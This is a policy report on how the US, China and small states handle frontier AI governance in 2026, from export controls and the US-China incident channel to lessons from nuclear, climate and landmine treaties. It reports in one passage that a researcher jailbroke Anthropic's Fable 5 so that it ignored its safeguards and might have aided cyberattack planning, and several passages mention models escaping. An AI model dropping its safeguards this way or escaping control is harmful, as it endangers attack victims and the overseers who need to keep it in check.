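At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation, said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. President Trump has said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The US government objects more to signing international texts than to attending meetings. American officials attended the Paris summit in February 2025 without signing its declaration, and they spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. The United States later joined neither of the two international calls for AI safety in the autumn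 of 2026.

At home, the administration relies on companies' cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release but are not required to, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licences. A code for AI companies that followed in September is also voluntary.

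Early access could still help other countries. If American officials find a dangerous ability and the developer fixes it before release, customers in Nairobi also get the safer model. But Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives the standards agency, NIST, only a consultative role. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It is unclear whether the new access will feed into that work or run separately.

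### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed an order ruling out compulsory licences, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying technology, but Anthropic designed Fable for the general public and gave Mythos fewer restrictions, for specialised uses.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the decision to an Amazon researcher who had found a way to make Fable 5 ignore its safeguards. This jailbreak might have helped an attacker plan a cyberattack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to the administration. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, according to Engadget's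 *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

Anthropic went further than the order required and blocked every user, including Americans, to be sure of complying. It objected that the same jailbreak worked on models that had been on the market for months.

Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "trusted partners" to use Mythos again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The partners were reportedly about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

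Lutnick's stated reason was that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* lists further commitments by Anthropic to work with US authorities on security protocols for these and future models, and to tell the government about malicious activity involving them. The company also added a safeguard against jailbreaks of Fable. The department kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises.

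This is the fastest and most visible case so far of a government changing a frontier developer's conduct. The Commerce Department took two models off the market worldwide with a letter, while the EU's AI Office had no power over these models until August and has yet to order a withdrawal. Foreign customers also benefited, since the new safeguard protects users abroad as well as in the United States. The case is the best available evidence for the claim that the US government can police frontier AI on everyone's behalf.

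The order is also the best evidence of what it means to depend on one government. It sorted people by nationality, so it treated citizens of NATO allies the same as citizens of China. When the department began to relax the order, it gave priority to American infrastructure. That mattered little for Fable, because all customers could return from 1 July, but it did matter for Mythos, where the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September.

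The reasons for the order were also hard for an outsider to test. If Anthropic was right that older models had the same weakness, the government had singled out two of several models that shared it. Reddie adds that the legal basis is unsettled. American export law covers goods, software and technical information that cross a border, whereas Fable's weights stay on servers in the United States and foreigners only send it questions. A court could decide that an answer to a question is not an "export". In late June the government took a gentler approach and asked OpenAI to limit the early release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Industry observers complained that nobody knew how officials chose them.

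Allies drew different conclusions from the embargo. Some complained about access at the Ankara summit in July. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued on 1 July that the embargo had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. Yet on 25 and 26 June, while the embargo was in force, ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. They may have judged that having a say in Washington would help them in any future embargo, or simply that they needed the chips.

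### China's plan, its organisation and its export rules

China's government presents itself as a supporter of global rules, a role the United States declines. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for a system of risk testing, for countries to share information about threats, and for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. The plan is not legally binding. At the same conference, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

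Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in the city, and names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. Arab48 adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. None of the European founders it lists belongs to the EU. The founders include small states such as Laos and Serbia, with between six and eight million people each, and middle powers such as Brazil and Indonesia.

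WAICO has a founding agreement, a headquarters and members, which is more formal structure than the United States has offered anyone. Its stated aims are that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" and develop in a healthy and orderly way. Xinhua's account includes no capability threshold, required test or right to inspect developers, Chinese or otherwise. Of the six jobs an international body might do, WAICO is best placed to convene governments, and it may also help members acquire technology. At the Shanghai conference, China's planning agency published examples of AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, including security governance.

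That emphasis suits the many governments that put capacity before safety in the UN consultations. Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build an alternative to existing institutions. China responds that WAICO upholds the UN Charter, and António Guterres attended the signing. The two descriptions are compatible for now, and WAICO's first decisions will be better evidence than its charter of which is more accurate.

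In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models. This could help a country with no testers of its own, though much depends on whether outsiders may test the newest Chinese models and publish what they find.

China's government can restrain developers. Since August 2023, a company has had to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators before offering a widely used chatbot to the Chinese public. These rules are binding law, and the US federal government has none for frontier models. But the Chinese rules deal largely with what a chatbot may say, including about politics, and they cover only services inside mainland China, so they do little to protect a user in Belgrade.

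On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the ministry issues a final list, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

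The Chinese draft and the American order of June work in almost opposite ways. The US government cut off people using a model over the internet, a kind of access the Chinese draft does not restrict. A foreign company that had downloaded an open Chinese model would keep it whatever the ministry decided later. But the ministry could stop a Chinese developer from installing its best unreleased system in a Serbian data centre, for example, and the Serbian government would have no more say than the Germans had in June.

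### The US-China talks, May to November 2026

The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first under Trump's administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026), though Biden administration officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024.

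Trade negotiators run the AI dialogue between the United States and China. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* carries a statement by China's commerce ministry that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up the dialogue within their economic talks and held a first session during the round of 20 to 23 September. Both men report more or less directly to their presidents and meet often, which is an advantage. But AI safety now shares an agenda with tariffs and farm goods, under a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce breaks down, the dialogue could end too.

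Xi Jinping visited Washington immediately afterwards. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), includes both. But according to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence".

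In November Xi and Trump met again, for about an hour, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is Xi's opinion, not a joint commitment. The table sets out what each side has put on record.

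| Subject | US government | Chinese government | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Fact sheet, September | Announcement, September | First session in September, next one due by the end of November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Fact sheet, September | Announcement, September | Neither side had said whether it was working |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent expected it, 10 November | Not in Xinhua's report from Shenzhen | An expectation, without published terms |
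| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent on television, 20 November | Xi's general remark on human control | No written text |
| Limits on training or release | Trump refused to put on "brakes" | Not in Xinhua's report from Shenzhen | Nothing agreed |

The military item made the most headlines but has the weakest basis. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains this. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, Bessent refers first to "any military decisions" and later only to a "major military operation". The second version would cover much less, because armies already use software to pick out targets in operations that nobody would call major. Neither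 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. In 2024 Xi and President Biden made a narrower commitment, which the White House put in writing, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands.

Testing is the more promising subject for talks on frontier risk. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Experts could do this without revealing a model's weights, and each country would benefit if the other's models were less likely to escape. But the exchange would not oblige either country to use the methods discussed.

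Trump had already set a limit in September, when he told reporters "I'm not looking to open it up" because, he said, the United States was ahead by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Before that summit he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observed that the leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement. The fact sheets that followed were not a formal agreement either, since each government published its own and neither created a legal duty.

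### Whether anyone would pick up the phone

The incident channel would do one of the six jobs, convening states in a crisis. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called for crisis hotlines between the West and China (Wickham, in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*). Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* explains her concern that if a faulty system disrupted essential services in several countries at once, a government might mistake the accident for an attack. A hotline would let the other side give early notice and help establish the facts. The same newspaper noted that neither the United States nor China had said whether their channel was operating.

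The published terms are thin. The White House gave no starting date, and it remains unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to reveal (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). If the channel had existed in July, an American official could not have known from these terms whether to report the Hugging Face break-in. The terms for the Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 were more specific. The memorandum set out the cable route and the teleprinters, and the line was working 71 days after diplomats signed it, about as long as the time between the Washington summit and Metreweli's speech.

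However, providing the equipment is easier than making sure that the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and the Chinese side declined. A duty to answer, or at least a habit of answering, would be more useful than a dedicated line. Regular sessions of the dialogue could build that habit, so it matters whether they take place on time.

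Other countries are not parties to the channel. Metreweli's proposal implies that Britain, which has one of the best testing institutes in the world, wants its own channel. Estonia or Barbados would hear of an incident only if one of the two governments, or the company, chose to tell them.

### Limits that would outlast Trump and Xi

Rivalry over chips is the most obvious constraint. President Biden restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump's Commerce Department tightened the limits again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. A Democratic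 president might soften the tone but would face the same choice. The country that is behind also has an interest in slowing the leader, so American officials will tend to distrust even sincere Chinese proposals for restraint.

Companies influence both governments because they have the technical knowledge. The June controls began with a tip from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models. The US government needed one company to tell it what another company's model could do, though Amazon's interests do not make its warning wrong. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, attended the Trump-Xi summits in May and September, where Nvidia's sales to China were at stake. China's ruling party controls its companies more firmly, but it also wants them to win customers abroad.

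Secrecy would be a problem under any president. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to an intelligence service, and the service loses that advantage if it tells a rival about the flaws. The American process for identifying frontier models is classified, so allies cannot learn from it which models the US government considers dangerous, or why. Officials could declassify some of this, but probably not the part that foreign governments most want to see.

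The United States' blanket rejection of global AI governance is specific to the Trump administration. In March 2024 the country sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote, and that September it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Domestic politics could shift again. Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat and one of the 435 members of the House, has called for a pause in advanced AI development. A new Congress could not make Trump sign a treaty, but it could pass binding rules for American developers that would also benefit people in other countries.

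Much of the present calm also depends on Trump and Xi personally. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump has two years left in office, and the dialogue has a better chance of continuing after he leaves if it has officials, a timetable and a written mandate by then.

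### What other countries get for choosing a side

Countries that align with the United States mainly want access to chips, models and investment. Pax Silica has 24 signatories, including three small states, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, which joined in June. Its founding declaration is not binding, but it comes with some funding. The State Department expects to award three grants of between $1 million and $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. At the same summit, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

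Joining exposes a state to American decisions. The June order affected even the partners that had already joined. The new chip rules also affect third countries directly, because a data centre outside China may lose its Chinese tenants. A government that has just endorsed a pro-growth statement will find it awkward to ask the same partner for stricter testing.

China offers founding membership in WAICO and models that anyone can download and keep. These are substantial benefits for Laos, which could not pay for much else. But a free model comes without a supplier who will fix it or warn of its flaws, and WAICO has so far not promised to tell its members what Chinese developers find in their tests. Members might also find it harder to buy American chips if relations between the two powers worsen.

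Middle powers have more room to combine the two or add conditions. Germany can sit in Pax Silica while the EU investigates American developers. Brazil brings WAICO a large market and can expect something in return. El Salvador and Serbia have little to withhold, so they depend on their patron's goodwill. Neither alignment gives them a vote on what OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory releases next. But they don't yet have to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

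## How small states shaped earlier treaties

Countries with as little to withhold from other states as El Salvador or Serbia have influenced treaties on nuclear weapons, climate change and landmines, and political scientists have spent decades studying how. Robert Keohane's essay *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969) sorted states into four groups by their effect on the international system rather than by their size. The lowest group, the "system-ineffectual" states, cannot change the system by acting alone or with a few others, and have to adapt to it. Keohane thought these states could still use international organisations to shape what counts as proper conduct, although each has little influence in so large a group.

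In *Small States, Great Power?*, Tom Long (2017) distinguishes three sources of power. A state may own something that others need, as Panama owns its canal; it may persuade a larger partner to act for it; or it may gain power in a group, through votes and shared institutions. Few small states own anything a frontier developer needs. Ireland comes closest, as the European base of many American technology firms, but the EU's AI Office, not the Irish government, supervises their general-purpose models.

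Small states are most successful at borrowing a great power's influence when the question is narrow and matters far more to them than to their partner. A scholar who claims such a success has to show that the great power would not have acted the same way anyway. Long expects groups of small states to lose, at least in the short run, when a great power's basic interests are at stake, and to do better when other governments have not yet decided what they want.

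*Norm Entrepreneurs* (Ingebritsen 2002) studies Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Iceland as campaigners for new standards of conduct. These countries have built reputations for mediating conflicts and protecting the environment, which is partly why other governments listen to them. *Scandinavia in World Politics* (Ingebritsen 2006) attributes their influence to domestic politics as well as legitimacy abroad. This route to influence suits rich countries that have had decades to earn a reputation. *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship* (Long 2017) proposes dropping the category "small state" and studying unequal relationships instead, because countries such as Switzerland and Mali have so little in common.

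Diana Panke, whose work Long draws on, studied how small delegations negotiate. A single UN committee can hold three to five negotiations at once, and a small mission may have one diplomat for all of them. Panke found that small delegations do best when they pick a few issues, build expertise on those, offer to chair meetings and start persuading others early. They also do better where each state has one vote or every state must agree.

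### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

Ireland had fewer than three million people and no nuclear industry in 1958, when its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. He proposed that the nuclear powers should not supply the weapons to other countries, and that those countries should not make them. The US State Department called the idea "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it, according to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* identifies NATO as the main obstacle, because the United States was considering plans to share nuclear weapons with its allies.

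Aiken saw that his resolution would not pass, so he withdrew it and asked only for a vote on one paragraph, which recognised that the spread of nuclear weapons was a danger. Nobody voted against it. He told the Irish parliament that the vote had achieved his main purpose (Oireachtas, *Nuclear Disarmament*, 1959). He came back with a new text every autumn until 1961. The figures for 1959 and 1960 come from the voting records for the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1959) and its 1960 successor of the same title.

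| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 (one paragraph, in committee) | 37 | 0 | 44 | Abstained | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| 1959 | 68 | 0 | 12 | For | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| 1960 | 68 | 0 | 26 | Abstained | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| 1961 | No vote | – | – | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Did not object |

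Aiken was sure of a majority after 1958, but in each of the first three years one superpower withheld its support. The 1960 text asked the nuclear powers not to relinquish control of their weapons to other states. In a telegram held at the National Security Archive, apparently from that November, the State Department conceded that the wording did not strictly rule out nuclear sharing within NATO, but called the distinction artificial. It wanted allies to join it in abstaining. Britain, which had seemed ready to vote in favour, abstained in December.

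The Kennedy administration, which took office in January 1961, was more willing than its predecessor to work with Aiken. That September both superpowers mentioned the spread of nuclear weapons in their own disarmament declarations. *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a confidential report to Dublin by the Irish diplomat Seán Ronan (1961), describes how his delegation then built agreement. The delegation showed drafts to American, British, French, Canadian, Polish and Soviet diplomats before publishing anything. To please Moscow, it moved the mention of inspection from the operative part to the preamble. It also refused a harmless improvement from El Salvador because other delegations had already cleared the wording.

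Sweden and seven other countries had a rival draft, which raised the question of whether states should refuse to host an ally's nuclear weapons. Ireland voted for that draft but would not co-sponsor it. It passed, although the United States and Britain opposed it in committee. Ireland's narrower text left existing NATO arrangements alone, and only France had trouble with it. French diplomats said they would have to abstain if there were a vote, so the Irish arranged for the Peruvian delegate to propose approving the text by acclamation instead. Noel Dorr, the most junior member of the Irish delegation, recalled the result in The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament* as true unanimity, with no reservations, though Ronan's report suggests that careful arrangement helped produce it.

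The major powers took seven more years to write the treaty that the resolution called for. The United States and the Soviet Union chaired the talks, and Ireland left the details to them. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, Aiken was the first minister to sign in Moscow. The treaty bars its non-nuclear members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear material. Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and nine have it today. Three of them, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* also lists the lack of enforcement provisions among the treaty's weaknesses.

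It is hard to say how much of this was Ireland's doing. Both superpowers had strong reasons of their own to keep the bomb from other countries, above all West Germany for the Soviets, and they might well have reached a treaty without Aiken. But he put the subject on the agenda three years before they agreed on it, and he gave them wording that both could accept. This is borrowed power in Long's sense, and it drew complaints from Irish opposition politicians that a "tiny country" was annoying its American friends over matters best left to the great powers.

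### The island states and 1.5°C

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) formed in 1990, before the UN's climate convention. It has 39 members, equal to about a fifth of the UN's membership, and they hold roughly 1% of the world's people. Most are small states, though Haiti and Papua New Guinea each have more than ten million inhabitants. AOSIS members emit too little to threaten anyone with more emissions, so they had to rely on argument, votes and publicity.

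EU ministers settled on a limit of 2°C of warming in 1996, according to Climate Analytics (2015), a research institute that advises the island states. From 2008 the alliance argued for 1.5°C instead. The government of the Maldives held a cabinet meeting under water in October 2009. That December Tillman Thomas, the prime minister of Grenada, asked the Copenhagen summit on the alliance's behalf to adopt a 1.5°C target (Common Dreams, 2015). Over 100 countries already supported that target, but the Copenhagen Accord adopted 2°C and promised only to consider 1.5°C in a later review.

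The islands had the numbers in 2009, but that was not enough. Over the next six years, they gained expert backing and large allies. *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (Ourbak and Magnan, 2017) credits the alliance with starting a "structured expert dialogue", in which scientists and delegates examined whether 2°C was safe. The dialogue's final report, in 2015, gave the islands an official document that took 1.5°C seriously. Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, then brought together a High Ambition Coalition, which the EU and the United States joined during the Paris conference. Ourbak handled relations with low-lying countries for the French presidency, so he saw these events up close but was not a neutral observer.

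The smallest delegations stretched their staff in ways consistent with Panke's findings. Ian Fry negotiated for both Tuvalu and the group of least developed countries, so the two groups heard each other's positions early. *Norm entrepreneurship and diffusion 'from below' in international organisations* (Corbett, Xu and Weller, 2019) calls this kind of diplomacy a "competent performance of vulnerability", in which a government uses its own weakness as a reason for others to listen. This requires skill and a real threat to the country.

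The island states asked in Paris for a limit "well below 1.5" degrees, according to the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*. The agreement of December 2015 commits its parties to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. Benjamin and Thomas (2019) note in *1.5 To Stay Alive?* that even this surprised many observers. The islands also won a separate article on loss and damage, meaning harm that can no longer be prevented, but the accompanying decision rules out using it as a basis for compensation. Fiji was the first country to ratify the agreement.

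The Paris Agreement is legally binding, but each government decides how much to cut its emissions. The 1.5°C goal changed what governments and companies promised. After the UN's climate panel reported on the goal in 2018, at the Paris conference's request, many of them adopted targets of net-zero emissions by about 2050, but their emissions changed much less. Warming passed 1.5°C for a full calendar year in 2024, and in January 2026 the United States left the agreement for the second time. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) calls the goal an "unreachable target" that nevertheless became the reference for climate action. After the UN climate conference of November 2025, the alliance said that countries "must do much more" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025).

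### Landmines and cluster munitions

Governments first tried to deal with landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that decides by consensus and where talks on autonomous weapons are now stuck. In May 1996 they agreed there to limit antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, but not to ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting everybody back within 14 months to sign a treaty banning the mines. Canada is a middle power, so the treaty is only partly evidence about small states, but Austria wrote the draft and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997.

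The rules at the Oslo negotiations on the mine ban treaty let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes, and could not block the treaty when the other countries refused. President Clinton then declined to sign, but 122 countries signed in December. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, and must destroy their stocks within four years. Long cites the treaty as an example of a norm that small and middle powers advanced without the great powers.

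The states behind the landmine ban had a lot of outside help. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of charities and survivors' groups, won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. The Red Cross had commissioned a study of mines in 26 conflicts, which concluded that their military value was limited. Serving and retired officers endorsed that conclusion, which took away the best argument for keeping mines.

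Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which are shells and bombs that scatter smaller explosives. Many of these fail to explode on landing and can later kill or injure the civilians who find them. When the consensus forum again failed to agree on negotiating a ban in November 2006, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. Five small states (Norway, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and the Holy See) led the effort along with Mexico and Peru. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty, and 94 signed it that December.

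States bargained hard over the definition of a cluster munition. The treaty exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself if it fails. This let some armies keep modern anti-tank shells while giving up the types that had caused most of the civilian deaths. The treaty also lets members fight alongside countries that still use cluster munitions, as NATO allies had insisted. Britain, a middle power that had resisted, gave up its stocks during the last days of the Dublin talks.

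Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed over 55 million mines. The treaty has also had some effect on countries outside it, though this is harder to prove. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, but it stopped exporting them before the treaty existed. Singapore has joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, yet its main arms company said in 2015 that it no longer made either weapon. In 2016 the American firm Textron stopped producing cluster munitions, saying the political climate had made it difficult to get approval for sales. By then, many banks and pension funds had excluded such manufacturers from their investments. The two companies are the most useful examples for frontier AI because their countries had joined neither treaty.

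The landmine treaty has come under serious strain since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia, which never joined the treaty, has mined large areas of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Four of the five are small states. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for, and the Biden administration sent Ukraine antipersonnel mines in 2024. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, in March 2025. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in both treaties.

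About 160 countries remain in the landmine treaty, so it has not collapsed. But for more than 25 years the norm held mainly among governments that did not expect to need mines. Several that came to fear invasion by a country outside the treaty decided within about three years that they could not safely give up mines.

### The nuclear ban treaty

Austria, Ireland, Mexico and others used the same method against nuclear weapons. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35 to start negotiations on a ban. The following July, a conference chaired by Costa Rican ambassador Elayne Whyte Gómez adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The treaty has been in force since January 2021 and has over 70 parties.

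None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and neither has any member of NATO, including Norway, which hosted the campaign's first conference in 2013. Supporters argue that stigma takes time to build and that the treaty already makes it harder to describe nuclear weapons as normal. So far there is little sign of this in what the nuclear powers do, since all are modernising their arsenals.

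Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban used nearly the same tactics as for landmines, with a change of forum, majority voting and a campaign that won a Nobel Peace Prize. But the US military could give up most landmines and fight much as before, while nuclear deterrence is central to how the United States, Russia and China plan to survive. Both results fit Long's expectation about basic interests.

### Which conditions carry over to frontier AI

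Aiken succeeded because he asked the superpowers to keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, which they themselves already had. A similar AI proposal would aim to stop criminals from using AI to help with pathogens or cyberattacks, and Washington and Beijing could both accept that without slowing their own developers. They might also accept a duty to warn other states when a model escapes. A limit on training would require the two powers to restrain themselves, so the nuclear ban is the closer precedent for it. The Irish approach also has a drawback for countries without frontier models. In 1961 Ireland's own deputy prime minister, Seán MacEntee, objected to a bargain that made permanent inequality between states respectable, and Kenya's government could make much the same objection to controls on who may have a powerful model.

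Small states already have expert and campaign allies on frontier AI. The UN panel has given small delegations a common description of the danger, and many laboratory employees signed July's call to prepare for a slowdown. Amodei and other company leaders have themselves asked for some restraint, which few landmine manufacturers ever did. But the companies hold most of the evidence on frontier models, whereas anyone could count mine victims in a hospital. An equivalent of the Red Cross study on landmines is also unlikely to find that frontier AI has limited value, so it would have to show instead that a particular safeguard places little burden on developers.

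A simple demand is harder to find for AI than it was for climate or mines. A degree of warming will mean the same thing in 2050, but a threshold set in computing operations becomes less meaningful as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Thresholds based on what a model can do last longer, though testers may disagree on whether a model has reached one. Demands about conduct seem most promising for a small state to champion. For example, "Tell affected governments within two days if a model escapes" is easy to remember and would apply as well to the models of 2030 as to today's.

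States can avoid a veto by negotiating in another forum, but that does not make the veto-holder join the treaty. The landmine treaty worked without the United States because more than 120 governments had mines, or plans to lay them, to give up. Few governments have a frontier developer to restrain. A treaty among the others would affect OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory only through what its members buy and allow on their markets, and in the earlier calculation of the race between two developers, a ban that covers a small share of sales has little effect. The treaty would need the EU or several middle powers as members.

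Stigma might affect an AI company faster than it affected any army, because the company depends on customers, investors and staff who can leave. Textron gave up one product line and still had a large business making aircraft and vehicles, but a frontier developer that gave up frontier models would have little left. Stigma is therefore more likely to work against a specific practice, such as hiding a break-in or releasing a model without outside tests. It would also have to outweigh the kind of fear that drove Estonia and Finland out of the landmine treaty. AI laboratories and governments already have that fear, since each believes that a rival may be about to pull ahead.

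Even the quickest of these campaigns was slow by the standards of the AI industry. The landmine treaty took 14 months from Axworthy's invitation to signature, the cluster munitions treaty about 25 months from Norway's invitation, the 1.5°C goal seven years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty almost ten years from Aiken's first attempt. The best score on CyberGym, the hacking test in the UN panel's report, more than tripled in about a year. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, offers one way for a treaty to keep up. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all of them without further ratification. A treaty on frontier models could fix the duties in its text and let members adjust the thresholds by a similar vote, if the United States and China were willing to join a body in which they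 could be outvoted.

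## The AI summits, the network of safety institutes and Singapore

Governments have also tried to deal with frontier AI more quickly than a treaty would allow. They have held a series of summits since 2023, and the public institutes that test AI models have formed a network. Promises made in either are not legally binding. Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, has belonged to both from the beginning and has put more work into them than any other small state.

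### From Bletchley to Delhi

The first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, focused on frontier risk. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or problems of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and promised to support research on frontier safety. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular evidence review chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

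| Summit | Endorsed by | United States | China | Next step agreed on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Support international research |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries at first count | No | Yes | None |
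| Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | None; a voluntary collection of tools for trustworthy AI |

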